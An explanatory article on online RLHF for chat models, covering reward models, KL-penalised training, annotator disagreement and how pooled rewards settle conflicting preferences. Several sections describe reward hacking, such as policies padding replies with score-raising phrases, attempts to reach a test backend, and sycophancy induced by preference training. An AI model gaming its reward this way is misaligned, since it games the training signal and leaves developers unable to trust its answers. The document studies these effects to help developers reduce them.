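# Handling conflicting human preferences and reward hacking in online RLHF for chat models

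## How online RLHF trains a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A programmer can write a test for whether a sum is right or code runs, but not for whether a reply to a worried user is good. Most people who see two replies, however, can say which they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to give answers that score well. Developers of chat models widely adopted it from 2022.

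The process starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers first fine-tune it on example conversations with good answers written by people or other models. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting SFT model already replies like an assistant. Later training changes which replies the model favours. In reinforcement learning, the chat model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

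### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user has taken the maximum daily dose of painkillers listed on the packet, is still in pain, and asks how much more would be safe. The SFT model produces two answers. Answer A explains at length why the limit exists, what an overdose does and which symptoms need hospital treatment. Answer B tells the user to take no more and call a pharmacist. Of 100 annotators, 69 prefer A and 31 prefer B.

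A reward model learns to predict such choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that gives a single number, r, for an answer to a given prompt. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability is 0.69, which matches the annotators. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the pairs. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

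A gap of 0.8 fits a population in which everybody finds A slightly better and sometimes picks B by chance. It fits equally well a population in which 69 per cent firmly want the full answer and 31 per cent firmly want the cautious one. The formula cannot distinguish between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as compression of many-sided, context-dependent values into one uncalibrated number, so quite different behaviours can end up with the same score.

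### Training the policy on the score

The policy then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy π's answer to it, and E is the average over both. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training started from, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the SFT model rarely gave. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat.

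This objective has an exact theoretical solution, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose an opening phrase adds 0.3 to the score of any answer, and the SFT model uses it in one reply out of 100. With β at 0.1, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and it appears in 17 replies out of 100. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 400, and it appears in 80. A small bias in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in the policy's behavior, and the size of that change depends heavily on β.

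There are far too many possible answers to compute the exact solution, so developers approximate it by trial and error. The standard algorithm in early RLHF was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy samples a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the critic, predicts their expected scores. The update then makes an answer's tokens (the word fragments that make it up) more probable where the result was better than predicted and less probable where it was worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent, based on one batch.

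Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO judges each by comparing its reward with the group's average. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 answers per prompt.

Best-of-N needs no policy training. The model samples N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This still optimises against the reward model, and more strongly as N grows. The KL divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary samples is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats for N = 16. Researchers like the method for experiments because they can easily set the amount of optimisation by changing N.

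### Offline and online feedback

In offline RLHF, developers collect the comparisons once, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the stored pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines two open recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that both place a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's developers labeled 125,000 of its pairs without human comparisons, marking a large model's answer as preferred and the answer from a small model of the same family as rejected. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often as before, and later training on checkable tasks did not remove the effect.

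During training, the policy's answers drift away from those in any fixed set of comparisons. The reward model was trained on answers from the SFT model or other models, and its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation then takes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. Superficial signs of quality can dominate the score there.

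Online RLHF responds by collecting new feedback as the policy changes. One round runs like this. Developers sample answers from the current policy on a fresh set of prompts. Annotators compare them. The developers retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, train the policy against the updated version, and begin the next round with the policy that results. (Many writers also call PPO with a frozen reward model "online", since the policy learns from its own fresh samples. Online RLHF in the stricter sense needs fresh feedback as well.)

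The reward model can unlearn a bonus for a phrase only from pairs in which one answer contains the phrase and the other doesn't. If the policy now starts every reply with that phrase, both answers in a new pair will contain it, so the annotators' choice between them gives no information about the phrase.

Online RLHF predates chat models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and kept training the reward model on new comparisons while the agent learned. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO in sequence to train a large language model to follow written instructions, though most of its comparisons were of answers from supervised models. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their preference models and policies roughly every week with new human feedback. Meta's Llama 2 (2023)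 also gathered comparisons in weekly batches, and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims conflicted. InternLM2 (2024), from a group led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used a single reward model with an added instruction specifying which preferences apply, and ran three online rounds. Its developers called this method Conditional Online RLHF, or COOL RLHF.

### Conflict and hacking in one example

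COOL RLHF aims to solve two problems, both of which appear in the painkiller question. The first is preference conflict, which occurs when people, or objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rank the same answers differently. The 69 annotators who want the full explanation may include nurses and people with chronic pain, while the other 31 may be thinking of a user who is confused or suicidal. A reward model whose only context is the text of the question gives each answer one score for all of these people, so the policy tends to give whichever answer the majority in the data preferred.

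The other problem is reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score through features that people do not value. Say that some answers in the data open with "Your safety comes first, so here is the full picture." Annotators who want detail take this as a promise of detail, while those who want caution take it as concern. Answers with that opening win slightly more often in both groups, mostly because they are careful answers, but the reward model learns to give the words themselves a higher score. The policy can then raise its score on every medical question by adding the opening, even when the answer is neither full nor safe. If training continues far enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

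Conflicting preferences strengthen the incentive for reward hacking. When annotators split evenly on substance, the reward model learns to give the full answer and the cautious one almost the same score. Adding a phrase that both groups like, for a bonus of 0.3, may then raise the reward more than any other change.

Real training runs produce phrases of this kind. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent. They point out that one such reply is harmless. An annotator looking at a single pair would have no reason to object to it. In a parallel run on creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

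### Preference rewards beside checks and rubrics

Learned preference scores no longer dominate reinforcement learning for language models as they did in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls this the method of choice for drawing out reasoning. Baldo and colleagues add that verifiable rewards tolerate much longer optimisation than preference models do. Some recent runs that use checks or written criteria drop the KL penalty, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The tool-use reward in that work still turns negative if the policy tries to reach the backend of its test environment, so its designers evidently thought such rewards could be gamed.

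A program cannot check the painkiller answer. The main alternative for such questions is a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a structured set of criteria covering several dimensions of quality. In the version that Plesner and colleagues use, a language model judges which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the sum of those criteria's weights divided by the sum of all the positive weights. A rubric for the painkiller question might give 5 points for explaining the limit and the danger signs, 3 for sending the user to a pharmacist, and −8 for suggesting a further dose. Answer A then earns 5/8 and answer B earns 3/8. An answer that meets both positive criteria without suggesting a further dose earns 1.

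Developers differ in how far they have replaced human comparisons with rubrics. Among those with detailed reports, the Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it stopped using single-score reward models for hard-to-check tasks. It now uses rubrics with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and the method needs only a small set of human annotations.

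NVIDIA has continued to base its chat training on human comparisons while changing the reward model that learns from them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained on public sets of human preferences, on the grounds that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses the same type of reward model throughout reinforcement learning and adds a final stage of pure RLHF. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company trains a separate "alignment teacher" for chat, mainly by RLHF and with newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed one from another strong model and averages its scores over several rubrics. The final Super model then learns from this teacher on 20 per cent of its prompts in one stage and 30 per cent in the next.

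Other teams combine reward sources or limit their use. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, combines fixed rules, scoring models and generative judges. It describes the scoring models as steady and efficient but easier to hack, and the generative judges as more robust but noisier. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon put RLHF last of eight training stages because its reward is the easiest to game and a late stage leaves less time for gaming. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent, and on hard prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent. The team commissioned no new human annotation, so any human feedback used in this stage was second-hand.

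The leading closed laboratories publish much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. This is good evidence that the company still pays for human comparisons, but it doesn't show how much they affect training.

Baldo and colleagues argue for keeping preference models in open-ended work. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while comparisons can capture qualities that people recognise but cannot easily list. A rubric also doesn't settle a preference conflict. Somebody has to decide that explaining the limit is worth 5 points and the pharmacist 3, and an annotator from the cautious camp would have reversed the numbers. Specialist training doesn't remove the disagreement either. Baldo and colleagues cite work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) in which psychiatrists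 rated language models' answers with a shared, calibrated rubric and still agreed poorly.

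## Finding and sorting disagreement in preference data

In the painkiller example, 31 of 100 annotators preferred the cautious answer. If the developers store only that A won, nobody can later tell whether those 31 feared an overdose, disliked long answers or misread the question. To find out, they need every individual label and an anonymous identifier for the annotator who gave it. Public datasets have often lacked both. The original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

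Disagreement in preference data has four sources. Annotators differ from each other, as when one prefers a response that explains and another prefers one that warns. A single annotator can be inconsistent, choosing response A on Monday and B on Thursday. Objectives can conflict, as when an annotator finds A more helpful and B safer but can give only one verdict. Finally, paid annotators can have different preferences than the people who will use the model, which is easy to miss because the annotators may all agree with each other.

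### How often annotators split, and over what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual annotators' labels in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, across 12,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. There are significant preferences on both sides in 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

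The order of the two datasets thus depends on the threshold chosen, and how annotators are asked probably matters too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had one group of annotators score answers one at a time and another group compare them. The two groups disagreed about some of the same answers, and their written explanations suggested that they considered different things in each format.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement. Three of them then used this list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100.

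| Cause of the split | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| Answering versus refusing | 5 | 4 |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20 | 0 |
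| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

Style accounts for far more of this disagreement than error does. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). An annotator who missed a false statement in the longer answer would look to them like someone who prefers detail, so the figures for errors may be too low.

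Asking people for their reasons need not be expensive, because they can usually choose from a fixed list. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gave 50 raters a list of 21 kinds of reason for preferring one answer to another, and they picked "other" only 8 per cent of the time.

All these rates also depend on which answers the annotators saw, so a low rate of disagreement can mean that the answers were too alike. If both answers to the painkiller question are cautious, people who want the full explanation cannot show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using hand-picked answers that leaned towards different values, and found wide differences within every country. The researchers then sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15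 per cent of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent.

### When the same person chooses differently

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured how often people contradict their own earlier preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the pairs (68 per cent). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better". With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers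 then used only the strong preferences for their reward model.

Suppose that all annotators have the same underlying preference about a pair, and that each gives the wrong label one time in five. An annotator who labels the pair twice then gives the same label both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same rate as the ten participants. Four such annotators all agree with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41, so 59 per cent of pairs would show a split even though everyone had the same preferences. This doesn't estimate the noise in MultiPref, because the two groups did different tasks and MultiPref's 39 per cent leaves out the mildest splits. But it shows that a high rate of disagreement alone is poor evidence that people want different things.

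Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a much stronger claim about self-contradiction. They used PRISM, in which people from many countries score answers on contested topics, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. They compared each person's ratings on pairs of very similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of such pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7 per cent.

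I̶n both datasets these figures probably overstate the problem.

 

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs in the main analysis, all with matching prompts, only 65 had identical answers and only 44 had both answers from the same model. Where the answers differed, the ratings may have differed because one answer was better, which is not a contradiction. The 136 pairs made up 19.9 per cent of the 683 candidates, whereas a robustness check on 43,933 pairs gave 54.9 per cent. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that ought to change the rating, such as how graphic a description of cruelty the prompt requested. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they give a fairer estimate of inconsistency. For those three, 29 per cent of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for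 help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 exact repeats to non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers with no opinion behind them. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. Since the researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent, these proportions don't apply to the rest of the data.

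### Objectives that pull apart

*Hummer* (2024), a preference dataset, was an early attempt to deal with competing objectives before training. GPT-4 labelled 400 pairs of answers with a preference, the objective concerned and a reason. The developers then assigned every pair in the dataset to the objective on which its two answers differed most. This makes the training data tidier, but it can hide conflict within a pair. The painkiller answers would be assigned to either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the preference on the other objective would be lost.

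A more direct way is to ask each annotator which answer is better on each objective, as well as which is better overall. For example, five annotators might all say that answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, but three choose A overall and two choose B. They disagree only about how much each objective should count.

However, people do not always judge objectives separately when asked to. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers on eight factors. The scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished the two. One psychiatrist also scored empathy and stating the limits of an AI almost as a single factor (a correlation of 0.90), while another scored them separately (0.05).

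### Paid annotators and users

The most direct way to test for this conflict would be to show the same answers to paid annotators and to the users who asked the questions. Most of the evidence is less direct.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared highly trained in-house experts with people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of answers. Each group marked the first answer as better, the same or worse. The groups matched on 70 per cent of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5 per cent, so in most of the mismatches one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as an annotator, and it matched the experts 64 per cent of the time and the external group 44 per cent. They present the 64 per cent as worse than the 70 per cent between humans, but the two figures aren't comparable because GPT-4 labelled only 85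 pairs, picked mainly because the human groups had disagreed on them. The data show little more than that GPT-4 was closer to the experts on disputed pairs.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits different groups favour. Their score runs from −1 to 1 and rises when people choose the answer that shows more of a trait. In MultiPref, the wordiness score was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers to their own questions, it was 0.16.

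Arena visitors asked different questions than paid annotators did and saw answers from different models, so the annotators' apparent preference for long answers, twice as strong as the visitors', could come from the people, the questions or the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) documents how far such datasets diverge, finding more false claims by users in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowd workers' comparisons, where factual topics dominate.

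*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids that problem, since its participants judged answers to their own questions. An AI judge that saw the same question and answers, along with the relevant facts about the user, predicted the user's choice only 59.6 per cent of the time. It also favoured personalised answers much more often than the users did. A paid annotator might do better than that judge, but would usually know less about the user. Collecting ratings from product users would avoid this lack of knowledge, but would introduce other biases.

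### Error to remove or information to keep

Researchers treat annotator disagreement in opposite ways. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a single true label for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator, then uses those scores in training. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from carelessness, but if it comes from values, a person who consistently sides with a minority may look unreliable. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference data reflect the diversity of human values, not annotation errors. It recommends that developers recruit annotators who reflect the target population, record their backgrounds and publish the individual labels.

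Disagreement can reflect real differences in preference on some pairs and labeling errors on others. The first thing to check is whether annotators make the same choice when they label a pair again. If they don't, there is little real preference to preserve. Consistent choices don't prove that the disagreement is real, because an annotator can miss the same mistake twice.

Raters' stated reasons help distinguish considered disagreement from careless rating. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes on a shared rubric, yet only 9 to 30 per cent of the variation in their scores, depending on the factor, reflected differences between the answers. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for how well they stated the limits of an AI, and explained in an interview that only a reply that reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional,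 deserved a high mark. A colleague was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. More careful reading would not have reconciled these positions, because both were considered.

Even so, the scores exaggerate the conflict that matters for RLHF. A rater who gives almost every answer a 2 has almost no preference between any two of them on that factor, and paired comparisons cancel out differences in strictness between raters.

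In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) also collected written reasons. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on local issues, with three answers per prompt and three people per answer. They could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most people accepted.

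That headline number is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers. If every judgement were an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have two or more majority-accepted answers. The written reasons are stronger evidence. For instance, on a question about speaking Malay in a private company, two of three people also accepted an answer that the majority rule would have dropped. They accepted it because it explained the tension between national identity and office norms. The study also shows that a forced choice can mark an acceptable answer as the loser.

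A difference between groups counts as information if it reappears in new data. The difference between experts and non-experts over wordiness did reappear, as Findeis and colleagues found nearly the same values in both samples of each group. Nationality is a cruder guide to preferences, because people within each country differed considerably in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

Removing supposed noise can also bias the result. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with less consistent ratings also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But for this test they measured inconsistency by the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, so somebody who draws a sharp line between mild and severe prompts on that theme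 would also score as inconsistent. The filter might therefore remove a more permissive view along with the noise.

### A sorting procedure

These findings suggest a procedure that a developer can run before training the reward model.

1. Keep every label, with an anonymous annotator identifier, the strength of the preference and a reason from a short menu. Allow ties, and make sure that the candidate answers really differ.
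2. Show a sample of pairs to the same annotators again after a few days. Hide their earlier choices and swap the order of the answers.
3. Classify the cause of each split, using the repeat labels, the reasons and separate verdicts on each objective.
4. Relabel the pair if the cause is an error, clarify the guidelines if people understood the task differently, and model the difference if people hold stable and reasoned views. Where nobody seems to have a preference, as with the greeting, record a tie or drop the pair.

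The following labels are invented. Five annotators judge three pairs twice, a few days apart, and each cell gives an annotator's two choices in order.

| Annotator | Painkillers | Loan interest | Brief summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, A | A, A |
| 2 | B, B | B, A | B, B |
| 3 | A, A | A, A | A, A |
| 4 | A, A | B, B | B, B |
| 5 | B, B | A, A | B, A |

On the first pass, every pair splits three to two, so the three cases would look alike in a dataset that kept only the vote counts.

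The loan question asks for the simple interest on £2,000 at 5 per cent over three years. Answer A gives the correct figure, £300. Answer B has a neater layout but uses compound interest and gives £315. Annotator 2 noticed the error on the second pass. Annotator 4 chose B both times, citing "clearer layout", so the developers would have mistaken this for a firm preference if they had looked only at the repeat label. They check the sum and have the pair relabelled with the correct figure shown.

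In the third pair, a user asks for a brief summary. Answer A has two sentences and answer B has six bullet points. The annotators who chose A wrote "short, as asked", and those who chose B wrote "covers everything". Under the guidelines, they had to prefer the more helpful answer, but no rule covered whether an explicit request for brevity comes first. The developers add that rule and collect new labels. They should also have a few annotators repeat the task under the old wording, because rewording alone can shift labels. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

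In the remaining case, the painkiller question, nobody changed their mind, neither answer contains an error, and both sides gave sensible reasons ("explains the danger" for A, "a confused person might take more" for B). This looks like a real preference conflict, but one pair isn't enough to establish that. If people repeat a choice only 68 per cent of the time, five unchanged answers will occur by chance in about one case in seven. The developers should therefore look at annotators 2 and 5 across many medical questions. If both keep choosing caution and giving similar reasons, clearer guidelines could hide the disagreement but would not resolve it, and the reward has to take it into account.

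## Choosing how the reward combines conflicting preferences

Suppose the developers collect more labels on the painkiller question and find that the conflict is real, with 60 per cent of annotators firmly wanting the full answer, A, and 40 per cent firmly wanting the cautious one, B. Training the policy still requires a reward for each answer. Developers usually pool all the comparisons and train one reward model on them, which resolves the conflict in a way nobody chose.

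### What pooling does to a 60/40 split

If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 60 per cent of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model that predicts this rate exactly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of A over B by exp(0.405/β). Assuming the SFT model gave the two answers equally often, a β of 1 makes this factor 1.5, and the policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the policy gives A 98 per cent of the time, even though the reward model predicted the annotators' preferences perfectly.

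Storing only the majority's choice makes this worse because every recorded comparison then favours A, and training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap far beyond 0.405. Many prominent projects reduce their labels to majority votes, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Keeping only a winner can also discard an answer that most people accept, as in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues.

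Pooling also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. The well-off users slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students, while poorer users badly need to hear about it. Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 unit each when the reply leaves out the grant, and the other 40 per cent lose 5 units each. If everyone picks the reply that is better for them, the reply without the grant wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and the pooled model again favours it by 0.405, even though its average benefit is negative (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

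In this example, noise in people's choices happens to stop the harmful reply from winning. If each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry, those who gain 1 unit from the harmful reply pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who lose 5 reject it 99 per cent of the time. It then wins just 44 per cent of comparisons. But with a slightly larger majority, it would win. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit. Their votes for the reply make up 51 per cent of all votes, so it wins however much the other 30 per cent lose. Someone who loses 5 units already votes against it almost every time, so a loss of 50 would add very few votes against it.

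### Pooling as a voting rule

With more than two candidate answers, pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer drawn at random from the candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers in exactly this order. The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, every answer y satisfies

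Borda(y) = average over candidates z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side grows with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Pooling preferences is harmless for some kinds of disagreement. The same researchers proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Careless labelling and scattered differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example does not, because one group has a large and systematic stake in one particular answer.

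Borda counts favour broadly acceptable answers, so the top score can go to an answer that nobody values highly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups of users choosing between summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second group's values are the reverse, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have the higher average value (1.33 against 1), but the medium one wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons and gets the top score. Its lead is only about 0.013, so even with β at 0.1 the policy would barely move towards it. A reward equal to the average value would have raised the odds of a long summary over a medium one by a factor of 28. The main problem with pooling here is that the policy fails to learn a useful preference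 for long or short summaries over medium ones.

The ranking also depends on the mix of candidate answers. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the candidates from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of two others, even though nobody's preferences change and the data are unlimited. This matters for online RLHF because the mix changes every round. Paraphrases can have a similar effect, since a policy that words the same answer in twenty ways increases that answer's share. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives near-duplicates less weight in the loss, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity.

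Real reward models also violate the theorem's assumption that each answer's score can be set freely, because they score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank answer A below answer B even when every annotator prefers A. Ranking that pair incorrectly may let the model fit many other comparisons better.

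### How much average benefit is at stake

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of the trained policy. They assumed that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter s, separate from the KL weight β, sets how reliably people choose. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one with probability sigmoid(s), which is 73 per cent at s = 1 and 99 per cent at s = 5.

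If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many candidate answers. D is 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5, where even the best method can guarantee only 39 per cent of the achievable benefit. It may seem odd that more reliable choices make the problem worse. The reason is that very reliable choices reveal only which answer a person prefers, while noisier ones also carry some information about how strongly. In the proof, a small minority treasures one answer and everybody else slightly prefers the rest, with the groups sized so that every pair splits evenly. The comparisons look the same whichever answer the minority treasures.

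RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is above D(s) and can be at most D(s)², which is 6.4 at s = 5. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in s. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, almost all comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference policy rarely gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the two answers that the policy has to choose between. The researchers left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Online RLHF is closer to that case, so the exponential result may not apply to it.

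Nash learning from human feedback does reach D(s), with or without a KL limit. It replaces the single score with a game between policies and looks for a mix of answers that no rival policy beats in more than half of comparisons. It needs a model that predicts which answer in any pair people would prefer, and in practice the policy trains against versions of itself. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes the three. But it doesn't protect minorities. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, it gives A every time when there is no KL limit.

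Other improvements change the loss or the data. Aouad and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair correctly. On users simulated from real people's data, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from 12 to 8 per cent. Their guarantee requires people's deviations from the average to be symmetric, so it doesn't cover their own 70/30 example, where the new loss would still pick the harmful reply. Halpern and colleagues report a more promising finding, that under mild conditions two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, are enough to work out which types of people are in the population. A developer who follows the sorting procedure from the previous section already has these comparisons.

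### Separate scores, added or switched

When the conflict is between objectives, developers can train a reward model for each and add the scores, for example as (1 − w) · helpfulness + w · safety. This makes the trade-off visible but requires separate labels and running more models during training.

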